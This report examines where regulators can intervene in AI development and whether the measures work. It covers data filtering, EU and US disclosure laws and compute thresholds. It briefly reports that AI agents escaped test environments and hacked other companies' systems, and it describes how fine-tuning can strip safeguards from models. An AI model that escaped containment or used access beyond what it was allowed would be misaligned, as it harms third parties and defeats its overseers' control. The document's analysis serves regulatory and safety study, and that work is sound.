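# Where regulators can intervene in the life of an AI system, and how to find out whether it works

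## What is a point of intervention, and what does it mean for one to work?

The regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the laws, official standards and formal commitments that governments use to try to limit harm from AI systems. The field is young and uneven. The European Union has a general statute, the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The United States has no comprehensive federal statute, and much of its binding law comes from the states (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, 2026). Some rules cover frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, which run chat assistants and software agents. Others cover one narrow product, such as a program that ranks job applicants.

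A point of intervention is a stage or component in the life of an AI system at which an outside body can require, check or stop something. The outside body is usually a regulator, but it may also be a court, an auditor or a large customer. The stages are gathering data, buying computing power, training a model, using it inside the company, testing it, releasing it, building products on it and monitoring those products in use. An intervention works if people suffer less harm than they would have without it. A signed law or a completed audit may or may not lead to that reduction in harm.

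### The life of one model

An imaginary developer, meaning the organisation that trains a model, starts by collecting data. It copies text from the web, licenses archives from publishers and pays people to write and rate sample answers. The collections are very large. One dataset of English text runs to 45 terabytes, according to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of unsolved technical problems by more than thirty researchers. A regulator could require a record of where the material came from, inspect it for private or illegal content, or forbid the use of some of it. A regulator who cannot see the dataset has to guess at its contents from the finished model's behaviour, and Reuel and colleagues judge that the methods for this are not yet robust.

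Next the developer needs computing power, so it buys specialised chips from a chipmaker or rents them from a cloud provider. A government could intervene through either supplier, by restricting chip sales or by requiring cloud providers to report customers who run very large jobs. Cloud providers already collect high-level information about their customers' workloads, but a customer could split one job across several accounts or providers to avoid being reported. Several laws also use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, to determine which models they cover, though this measure has its own difficulties.

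During training, software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the output fits the data. Only the developer acts at this stage. An outsider could demand notice of a large training run or require protection against theft of the parameters. An outsider could also, in principle, stop a run if someone outside the company knows about it.

Companies often use a finished model internally before any customer sees it, and this use is hard for outsiders to observe. Harm can begin at this stage. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers, reported that their AI agents (models that carry out tasks by operating software) had hacked into other companies' systems (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). The agents had got out of test environments, according to Reuters (December 2026). A rule that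 takes effect only at release comes too late for such an incident. To address it, a regulator has to ask how the company uses its own models and how it contains its tests.

Regulators can also intervene at the testing stage. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. The developer may run it alone or invite outside testers. A regulator could require certain evaluations, repeat them, or make release depend on the results. Reuel and colleagues call the assessment of some parts of AI systems more an art than a science, which matters a good deal if legal permission depends on it.

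How a developer releases a model determines what anyone can do about it later. If the developer keeps the parameters on its own servers and sells access, it can still add a filter, close an abusive account or switch the model off. If it publishes the parameters, it has released an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. Nobody can recall the copies, so an outsider can stop the release only before publication.

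Suppose now that a software firm builds a hiring tool on the model and an employer starts to use it. The employer is a deployer, an organisation that uses a model or a product built on one. An outsider could require the employer to test the tool on its own applicants, tell them about it and keep a person in charge of the decision. Checks at this stage catch problems that inspecting the model alone would not show. *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) gives a case from medicine. Healthcare algorithms predicted patients' costs without bias, but their users wrongly took predicted cost as a measure of how ill a patient was. Minority patients had less access to care, so less money was spent on them, and they could look healthier than they were.

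Once the tool is running, it starts to affect people, either as users or as applicants who never chose it. A regulator can demand records, collect complaints, require incident reports, order a correction or impose a fine. Shen and colleagues consider it fairly easy to monitor a system once somebody has chosen what to measure. Making that choice is harder, because every method for spotting abnormal behaviour needs some prior idea of what abnormal means.

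The last stage is withdrawal, when the employer cancels its contract or the developer shuts the model down, perhaps because a regulator has ordered it to. Sometimes the regulator will want a narrower change, such as removing one person's data from a model that stays in service. Engineers call this machine unlearning, and Reuel and colleagues list it among the open problems.

### Rules that act before harm and rules that act after it

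The law can act before harm occurs, as when it requires a test before release, or afterward, as when an injured person sues. This distinction applies at every stage. For example, a rule about data can either ban collecting certain material or provide for damages after the material has been used.

Acting before harm occurs requires somebody to predict which systems will be dangerous and in what way, and it imposes costs on every covered firm, including those whose systems would have hurt nobody. Those costs are easiest to justify where the harm would be very large or impossible to undo, since a court cannot make a defendant pay more than it owns. A rule that applies after harm occurs deals with an event that has already happened, which is a great advantage when the technology is new. But somebody has to notice the harm, trace it to a system and find a party that can pay. A rejected job applicant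 may not even know that software ranked the applicants. Fines and damages also prevent harm only to the extent that firms expect them and take care in advance.

Many rules act both before and after harm. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the European Union's AI Act to ban, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider (the Act's word for whoever puts a system on the market) may not offer a system intended for this purpose, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly generates such material and lacks reasonable safeguards. These prohibitions apply before harm occurs, but the safeguards must also let the provider correct misuse that it later observes or hears about. For deployers, the ban covers only use for the forbidden purpose. Incident reporting also acts both before and after harm, since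 a report follows one accident and may prevent another.

### What an outsider needs in order to act

A regulator needs to know where to act and have the means to act there, so Reuel and colleagues sort their open problems by target and by capacity. Targets are the parts of an AI system that a rule may apply to: data, compute (their word for computing hardware and its use), models and algorithms, and deployment. Capacities are the things that a regulator, auditor or developer must be able to do. Four capacities apply to each target separately, and the grid below gives one or two of the paper's tasks for each pairing of these capacities with a target.

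| | Data | Compute | Models and algorithms | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Find problematic material in a dataset | Tell AI training from other work on the same chips | Test reliably what a model can do | Measure the effects on people |
| Access | Let outsiders study a dataset without exposing private information | Give outside researchers computing power | Let outsiders examine a model | Let outsiders see records of use |
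| Verification | Check which data the developer really used | Check where a chip is and what work it does | Check a claim about a model's properties | Check the result of an audit; check whether content is AI-generated |
| Security | Stop users from extracting the training data | Make chips that resist tampering | Prevent theft of a model | Detect attacks; make models resist harmful modification |

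The hiring tool shows how the capacities differ. Its maker states that it selects men and women at similar rates. To check this, an auditor first needs access to the tool and to the records of real applicants. Assessment means measuring the selection rates. Verification means confirming that employers run the same version the auditor measured. Security keeps outsiders from stealing the applicants' records or altering the tool. A failure in any one of these capacities can undermine the audit. Shen and colleagues say that a requirement nobody can check does not protect effectively.

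Two further capacities apply to all four targets. One is operationalisation, or translating a legal phrase such as "adequate safeguards" into a procedure that an engineer can follow. The other is ecosystem monitoring, or tracking the industry as a whole, its supply chains and its likely next developments.

Reuel and colleagues see three uses for technical work of this kind. It can identify a need for action. For example, someone who follows progress in video generation might warn of convincing fakes before they spread. It can inform a choice between policies, such as a register of models and a duty to disclose facts about them. It can also enhance the options by making new policies possible. If auditors had robust ways to test a model without seeing its parameters, a legislature could require more thorough audits than it can now.

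The catalogue is a list of gaps. It describes many of the tools as hypothetical and does not claim that solutions are feasible. It also warns that the capacities can conflict. For example, giving more people access to a model's parameters increases the number who could leak them.

### The instruments and their dates

Current rules cover only some of the possible points of intervention. The AI Act applies in steps, which the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* sets out. Duties for providers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. The Act also sets duties for systems it classes as high-risk, which include hiring software and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Regulation 2026/1744 postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and from August 2027 to 2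 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* records the regulation's final approval on 29 June 2026. The European Union said it postponed the duties because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late, which made compliance a heavier burden than expected. As of December 2026, employers in Europe therefore do not yet owe job applicants anything under the Act's high-risk rules.

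California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as laws about transparency, incident reporting and safety frameworks. A safety framework is a document in which a developer publishes how it assesses and limits severe risks. California's SB 53 came first, taking effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires all frontier developers to publish reports on their models and to notify the state's Department of Financial Services of critical safety incidents, as defined in the law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and keep to it. A new office in the department can write further rules, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE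 Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). It is the only one of the three laws to require independent audits, which large developers must undergo every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

New York City's Local Law 144 is older and far narrower. It requires employers who screen candidates with automated tools to get an independent bias audit.

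The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary pact that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX (which owns the developer xAI) signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The one-page text calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", as Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). According to The Straits Times, the auditors are to assess whether systems work as their designers intended, but a system that does so can still hurt people.

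| Instrument | Force | Dates | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: banned practices | Binding | 2 February 2025; ban on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material from 2 December 2026 | Release and use |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Binding | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Data, training, testing and release |
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | Binding once the duties apply | 2 December 2027 (stand-alone); 2 August 2028 (in regulated products) | Product building and use |
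| California SB 53 | Binding | Signed 29 September 2025; in effect 1 January 2026 | Developer's processes up to release; incidents |
| New York RAISE Act | Binding from 2027 | Final version signed 27 March 2026; in effect 1 January 2027 | Developer's processes up to release; incidents |
| Illinois SB 315 | Binding from 2027 | Signed July 2026; in effect at the start of 2027; audits from 2028 | Developer's processes up to release; incidents |
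| New York City Local Law 144 | Binding | Passed 2021; enforced from July 2023 | Use by the deployer |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Signed 29 September 2026; first deadlines 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | Developer's internal controls and testing |

The three state laws and the Accord mainly concern how a company organises itself, such as what it writes down, whom it tells and which committees meet. Reuel and colleagues left organisational processes out of their targets because their difficulties are mostly not technical, though they grant that such processes could also be regulatory targets. Mapping existing law onto their grid therefore requires a fifth column for organisational processes.

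### From rule to result

A rule reduces harm through a series of links called the effect chain. The rule has to cover the system, the firm has to comply, and compliance has to change the firm's practice, not just its paperwork. The new practice then has to change the system or how people use it, and that change has to reduce harm. If any link breaks, the rule won't reduce harm.

The AI Act offers examples at both ends. The first is a gap in coverage. When the high-risk duties begin, systems already on the market will fall under them only if their design changes significantly after that date, though systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. A hiring tool that a private employer bought in November 2027 and that nobody redesigns may therefore never be covered. The example at the far end is the Act's duty to mark AI-generated pictures, sound and text.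 Even if every provider complies, the public may be no better protected, because Reuel and colleagues found it unclear whether existing marking methods achieve what policymakers want.

Compliance depends partly on what an enforcer can do. The AI Office, the European Commission's supervisory body for AI, can order the companies under its direct supervision to give it access to their systems. It can also inspect their premises and charge a firm that refuses up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of refusal. Comparisons of national rules seldom consider even enforcement. Prabhakar and colleagues score the AI policies of seven countries and the EU by what the official documents provide, and state that the scores do not estimate enforcement success or outcomes.

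A made-up example shows how quickly an effect shrinks on its way down the chain. A rule covers 60% of risky systems. Half of the covered firms comply. Where a firm complies, the safeguard cuts harm by 40%. If harm is spread evenly across the systems, total harm falls by

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.12, or 12%.

None of the three figures looks disastrous, and yet 88% of the harm remains.

Because the reduction is the product of the three links, an extra percentage point always adds the most at the weakest link, which here is the safeguard. Ten more points of coverage would raise the reduction from 12% to 14%, while ten more points of compliance would raise it to 14.4%, and ten more points of safeguard strength would raise it to 15%. Perfect coverage alone would raise the reduction to 20%, perfect compliance alone to 24%, and a perfect safeguard alone to 30%.

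Cost can reverse the ranking. A point of compliance is worth four fifths of a point of safeguard strength (0.24 against 0.30), so if hiring inspectors can raise compliance by a point for less than four fifths of the price, the money is better spent on inspectors. The ranking also depends on how finely one divides the chain. The 40% figure combines everything that happens after a firm complies. Suppose the safeguard halves harm wherever it is really in place, but only 80% of complying firms put it in place and the rest just file the documents. The total is still 12%, but compliance and safeguard strength now tie as the weakest links at 50% each, so a regulator has no good reason to put everything into a better safeguard rather than into compliance.

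The even spread of harm is also a strong assumption. If the covered systems cause 90% of the harm, the same rule removes 18% of it. If instead the firms that comply are the careful ones, and cause only a quarter of the harm from covered systems, the rule removes 6%. Counting systems or firms can therefore make the rule's effect look smaller or larger than it is.

The length of the chain matters when choosing between kinds of rule. The American Enterprise Institute defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. A disclosure law is indeed less likely to lock a bad safeguard into law, but more steps have to succeed before it has an effect. Someone has to read what the developer publishes, understand it, and have some way to make the developer behave differently.

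All of these percentages are reductions relative to the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the rule, not what happened before it. Suppose that harm stood at 100 units last year and that use of AI systems grows by a quarter this year. Without the rule, harm would rise to 125 units. With it, harm rises to 110. The rule has prevented 15 units of harm, but someone who reads in a newspaper that harm rose by 10% after the law took effect might conclude that the law had failed. It is just as easy to give a rule too much credit. If half of the complying firms would have installed the safeguard anyway, because their customers or insurers wanted it, then the rule did not cause six of the twelve points in the first example.

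Nobody observes the 125, so an evaluator has to estimate it from firms, places or periods the rule did not cover. A fair comparison is hard to find when a few developers sell the same model almost everywhere at once.

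## Can rules about training data make models safer?

Training data is the first place regulators can intervene. Rules can require developers to remove dangerous material before training, or to describe the data publicly. Most of the experimental evidence is about removal, while the European Union and California have passed laws about description.

### Removing dangerous material before training

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first phase in which it learns to predict text from an enormous collection. Developers then train it further to behave well, which includes refusing dangerous requests, but this later training leaves the knowledge in place. Anyone who can change the model's parameters can make that knowledge usable again by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little more on examples they choose. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et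 al., 2025) reports that existing safeguards of this type consistently fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. A step is one adjustment of the parameters after the model has processed a small batch of text.

If a model's training data contained nothing about a subject, an attacker has no knowledge of it to restore. The attacker would have to teach the model the subject, which takes good teaching material and someone who can recognise it. This makes filtering training data especially attractive for open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw the copies once they are released.

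O'Brien and colleagues tested the idea on biological knowledge that is harmless in itself but close to what a weapon-maker would need. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from a different version of the same data. One version was unfiltered. For the others, a program first searched every document for terms on a blocklist, and about 92% of the documents passed. The strict filter discarded the rest. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents for the last phase of training and cleared nearly half of them. The classifier added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

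The standard multiple-choice test of such knowledge is flawed because always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version in which the model never sees the options side by side, and on it the filtered models scored about as well as chance. The filtered models showed no clear loss of general knowledge or reasoning.

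Then the researchers attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps, over ten times as long as the best safeguards added after training. A second test used encyclopedia text unrelated to the subject. The filtered models did not change, but even this text quickly undid the main rival method, circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its own processing of a harmful topic.

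Ten thousand steps is still a modest obstacle. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They expect the text to be harder to obtain. The research dataset they used, together with its tests, had cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would take rarer expertise. Nobody has measured how an attacker's success depends on the effort put into the text, so we don't know how much protection this gives.

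Filtering also does not stop a model from using information it receives after training. The filtered models answered well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer, and an assistant with a search tool can find such passages by itself. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the passage, so it complements filtering, but no combination withstood both fine-tuning and supplied text together. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could read the passage directly, so the model would add little. It could add more if it can explain and apply the passage, which a multiple-choice test does not measure.

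Filtering training data seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. In earlier experiments by other groups, models whose training data contained less toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate into harmful answers. *Deep Ignorance* speculates that this is because precise technical knowledge comes from a small set of documents, while rudeness or a willingness to help with a crime requires no such knowledge. If this is right, filtering rules should cover narrow bodies of technical knowledge, and other measures should address bad conduct.

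A follow-up, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), supports the same conclusion. It used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to remove it while keeping biology, by filtering out individual tokens instead of whole documents. The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was as poor at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When whole documents were removed, the equivalent figure was only about one-thirtieth. The effect grew with model size, and the filtered models could still learn to refuse medical questions.

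This related experiment covers a different subject, so it is not a replication, and both experiments used models far smaller than frontier models. The trend with model size is encouraging, but a much larger model might infer the missing facts from related science that the filter leaves in the training data. Neither experiment rules that out.

The lost text may also be a bigger drawback of filtering than the computation. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that large models with enough training did best with no quality filter, and even gained from text that developers usually discard. Those experiments tested filters for low-quality text rather than dangerous text. Still, the strict filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 8% of pretraining documents for a single subject, so a rule that covered ten subjects could remove a lot of useful text unless the classifiers were good.

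Developers already filter training data for some purposes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal details from a new model's data, but leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to future work. By 2025, several frontier developers had mentioned filtering harmful content, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none gave precise details of what it removed, how much, or how it had checked the result. Outsiders therefore can't tell a careful filter from a token one, which is a reason to consider requiring disclosure.

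### What the disclosure laws require

The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the format. A provider gives the size of its data in very broad ranges (for text, the middle range is 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens). It names the large public datasets it used, describes what its crawlers collected from the web, and states whether it trained on its users' data or on the output of other models. It also describes how it respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content. It does not have to list individual works or disclose the mix of sources, and it has to give little more than a yes or no about licensed material. The field on illegal content would not show whether a provider had used a filter like the one in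 *Deep Ignorance*, because most of the science that such a filter removes is legal.

California's AB 2013 requires similar disclosures but is less precise. It lists 12 categories of information, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026), including the sources of the data, any copyrighted or personal material, and how the developer cleaned or modified the data. The bill first required "a description" of the datasets, but legislators reduced this to a "high-level summary" after industry objections. The law does not define "high-level" and has no provisions on trade secrets, as Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) points out. The exemptions in the table come from AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, and the cut-off date for older systems comes from CADE's *California implements training data transparency rules for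 generative AI systems*.

| | EU summary | California AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | General-purpose models on the EU market, including open-source ones | Generative AI systems released or substantially modified since January 2022, except some for security, aircraft operation and national defence |
| Applies from | 2 August 2025; older models have until 2 August 2027 | 1 January 2026 |
| Format | Fixed template | None fixed |
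| Web sources | Top 10% of domains by amount of content (less for small firms) | General description of sources |
| Enforcer | AI Office, since 2 August 2026 | None named; probably the state attorney general |
| Largest penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $2,500 per violation |

The European Commission gives several reasons for disclosing training data. Rightsholders, such as authors, and people whose personal data was used need to know what a developer trained on before they can enforce their rights. Firms that build on a model can judge whether its data is diverse enough for their customers. Researchers can study its limitations and risks, and competitors and users can see whether a provider trained on their models or their data. These are respectable aims, but most concern rights and markets. Disclosure could improve safety mainly by helping researchers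 and the firms that build on models.

### Three fallacies about disclosure

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Stanford University, identifies three fallacies in data transparency laws. Each involves overlooking a gap somewhere between the text of the law and the protection it is meant to provide.

The specification gap is the difference between what a law aims to achieve and the information it requires. A statement that the data "may include copyrighted material" doesn't tell a novelist whether a developer trained on her book. She needs to be able to submit the book and get a yes or no. The paper calls this membership access, and no current policy requires it. Someone who wants to know whether the data represents the population needs a large random sample or the whole dataset. Even that may not show how the model behaves, because a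 developer can train a fair model on skewed data by giving more weight to underrepresented examples.

The enforcement gap is the difference between what a law requires and what anyone makes companies do. Advocates of disclosure often compare it to nutrition labels, so Shen, Liu and colleagues looked at how the United States enforces those. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of randomly sampled products misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later stopped random sampling, and from 1998 to 2008 it secured only two court injunctions over misleading labels. AB 2013 is in a weaker position because it gives no agency the job of enforcing it. The attorney general can probably sue under California's Unfair Competition Law. A private party can do so only after losing money because of the missing disclosure itself, and cannot collect the civil penalty.

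Under these conditions a firm may rationally prefer to keep quiet. A frank disclosure gives evidence to people who might sue over copyright or privacy, and it may help competitors. Suppose it raises the chance of losing a $100 million lawsuit by one percentage point. That costs the firm $1 million on average, as much as the maximum California penalty for 400 violations. But a European fine of €15 million outweighs an expected loss of €1 million once the chance of having to pay it passes about 7%. The developer xAI sued in 2025 to block AB 2013, arguing that the law forces it to speak and to give up trade secrets.

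The last fallacy is to assume that accurate information will have an impact. Few ordinary customers will read a long account of data sources, and those who do may find no better alternative if every large model is trained on much of the same internet. Companies may also respond by over-reporting. After a US law required labels to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, because doing so carried less risk of a penalty. A developer could likewise declare that its data may contain everything. Shen, Liu and colleagues would therefore write disclosures in a standard format for journalists, academics and charities who can interpret them. They would also make one agency responsible and set penalties in proportion to the violation.

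### What companies have published

The European duty had no enforcer in its first year, and most large developers did little to comply. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty began, with only a very brief description of its data, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*. Google did much the same with Gemini 3. In January 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found four summaries, none for a leading commercial model, and a Microsoft document that resembled a summary. It found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The Tech Policy Press article *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) suggested that the companies were exploiting the gap between the start of the duty and the start of enforcement.

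Days after enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab, which had run the January search, counted 39 summaries and thought 20 more were missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. By early December the lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that seemed to lack one.

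The timing suggests that the prospect of fines prompted companies to publish summaries, but the evidence is weak because developers kept releasing models and nobody can observe what they would have published without the deadline. The quality of the summaries improved less than their number grew. The summary for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra earned a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's recent models scored about the same. The best grades went to smaller projects such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. In August the AI Accountability Lab had found that no provider listed the web domains it crawled, although providers are supposed to list them in the template. Many summaries also did not make clear which version of a public dataset the developer had used.

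These grades are somewhat harsh as a measure of legal compliance. Blankvoort and colleagues scored each summary on up to 242 points and counted optional fields as mandatory to reward firms that volunteer more, so a provider that disclosed only what the law requires would lose marks. The missing domain lists do count against compliance, though, because the template requires them from anyone who crawls the web for training data.

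California got a quicker response despite its smaller penalty. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all posted documents soon after AB 2013 took effect. Anthropic's was the most detailed, while Google's was a brief statement covering all its generative products. Shen, Liu and colleagues judge none of them specific enough to protect personal data or copyright, or to prompt changes in training. A likely reason for the speed is that a vague answer takes almost no effort and reveals little that a future plaintiff could use. In terms of the effect chain, both laws have produced documents, but the evidence so far does not show that either has changed what goes into a model.

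### The missing tools

A regulator who requires filtering can partly avoid needing access to the training data by having the finished model tested. An auditor could fine-tune the model on the forbidden subject and record how much training it takes to recover the knowledge, as O'Brien's team did. Such a test can reveal a bad filter, but passing it doesn't prove that a filter is good, because a more skilled attacker might recover the knowledge with less training. To check a developer's disclosure about its training data, an auditor needs more direct access to the data.

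To check whether a developer trained on a text it declared, an auditor can compare how well the model predicts that text with how well it predicts similar text from outside the training set. It is much harder to find out whether the developer also trained on data it didn't declare, because the auditor has to guess what to test for. The auditor also can't rely on whether the model repeats a document, because a model can learn from a document without ever repeating it, and Shen, Liu and colleagues cite experiments in which models completed passages word for word without having trained on them.

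Data owners can prepare better evidence by planting canaries, strings that should appear nowhere else, in their data and then looking for traces of them in a model. This works only if the developer's data cleaning doesn't remove the canaries. Cryptography could cover the whole dataset by having a developer publish a digital fingerprint of its data before training and later prove that every training step used only matching data. The proofs still need to become more efficient, and a trivial change to a text alters its fingerprint even when the meaning stays the same.

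Anyone searching a very large dataset has to decide what counts as a match. When a US court allowed data owners to inspect OpenAI's training data, an inspector searching only for exact phrases would have missed paraphrases, typing errors and translations. Researchers need a definition of a match that allows for such changes, and indexes compact enough to search quickly. *Deep Ignorance* offers a partial answer for dangerous subjects. Its full filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 high-end chips, and an auditor with access to a developer's data could run the same kind of search.

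Giving outsiders access to training data is difficult because the data contains private material and trade secrets. Membership queries, which ask whether a particular item is in the dataset, would expose very little, but somebody has to check the answers against the real dataset. One proposal is to keep the data inside a sealed part of a processor, which certifies what program it is running before it receives the data. An outsider could then trust the result without reading the text. Engineers have not yet made this practical for modern training.

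Tracing a model's behaviour to its training data would help a regulator choose the right rule. If a model gives a dangerous answer, the cause may be a document that a filter should have caught, or it may be something in the conversation, which rules about training data can't control. Attribution methods estimate how strongly each piece of training text influenced an output. Rathi and Radford cite work in which that influence varied substantially from token to token within one document, so even a correct list of documents may be too coarse to explain an answer.

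## Do limits based on computing power catch the right models?

Outsiders can observe computing power more easily than training data. A large training run needs thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, and only a few companies make such chips or rent them out at that scale. Developers can also estimate the size of a run before it begins, so regulators can impose duties before the model exists. For years, more computing power fairly reliably meant a more capable model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes an international way to pause AI development, therefore treats compute as a "pragmatic, albeit indirect, proxy for AI risk".

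Some laws set thresholds based on the computing power used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). The provider must then assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

### Counting the operations

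A common estimate of training compute is

C = 6ND

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data therefore needs

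6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

This model is above the European limit and below the Californian one. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the developer gets 40% of that in practice, training the model takes about 10,000 of these chips running for 100 days. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 29,000 chips over the same period.

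Many large models use only some of their parameters on each token, and N in the formula should include only those. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion on each token would need 4.5 × 10²⁴ operations for the same data, which is below both limits. The formula leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model generates many attempts at a task and software rewards the good ones.

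### Two kinds of error

Like a medical screening test, a compute threshold uses an easy measurement to decide which models deserve closer attention. It produces both false positives (harmless models subject to the duties) and false negatives (dangerous models exempt from them).

Suppose that developers release 100 models in a year and that ten of them could help someone do severe harm. A computing limit that catches 12 models, seven of them dangerous, misses three dangerous models and imposes duties on the developers of five harmless ones. A lower limit might catch 40 models, nine of them dangerous. It would miss only one dangerous model, but it would impose duties on the developers of 31 harmless ones. That may be acceptable if developers only have to send the regulator a short notice, but far too burdensome if they have to obtain a licence.

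Nobody can fill in these numbers for real models without an independent measure of which ones are dangerous. *Small models, big threats* (2026) offers partial evidence. It estimates the compute that several kinds of harmful campaign would need, and finds that current limits allow that much. It also estimates the compute needed for ordinary business and academic work, such as recommendation systems and audio or video generation, and finds that limits low enough to block the harmful uses would disrupt much of this work too. So for these harms, no single compute limit separates dangerous uses from harmless ones. The result is weaker evidence against SB 53, because that law concerns catastrophes with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to the California State Assembly, and those may require more capable models.

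Both kinds of error grow over time if the threshold stays fixed. The compute used for frontier models has doubled roughly every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), so ordinary models eventually exceed any fixed threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028. The research institute Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either cope with many models or raise the threshold.

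Raising the threshold would make it miss more of the capable models that were trained with less computing power. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts models on a common scale of capability and estimates that better algorithms improve efficiency about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two years, which is below even the European threshold. Because the growing number of models is a reason to raise the threshold and the growing efficiency of training is a reason to lower it, a regulator who can change only that number has to choose which error to tolerate.

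### Four routes below the line

A developer can also build a capable model that stays under the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos identified four ways to do this, which Ansari (2026) recounts in *Beyond Training*. Each depends on what the regulator counts toward the threshold.

A developer may be able to stay under a computing threshold by fine-tuning a smaller existing model, because the total looks small if the rule counts only the newest round of training. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that SB 53 avoids this by adding later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications to the original run. But the law's definition of a developer may reopen the gap. According to the California Department of Technology, a frontier developer is a person who trains a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough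 computing power on it to meet the threshold. If one firm trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and another adds 3 × 10²⁵, the total exceeds the threshold of 10²⁶, but neither firm has used that much. On a plain reading, the model would count as a frontier model, but neither firm would count as a frontier developer.

A developer can also use less compute by reusing components of other models. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all the compute a project uses, including for work that is repeated or discarded, because counting only the final training run would leave loopholes. The paper would exclude the compute used to create open resources that already existed. This is fair to a small firm building on an open-weight model, since the firm didn't pay for the original training, but it means the total measures the firm's effort and understates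 what the model can do.

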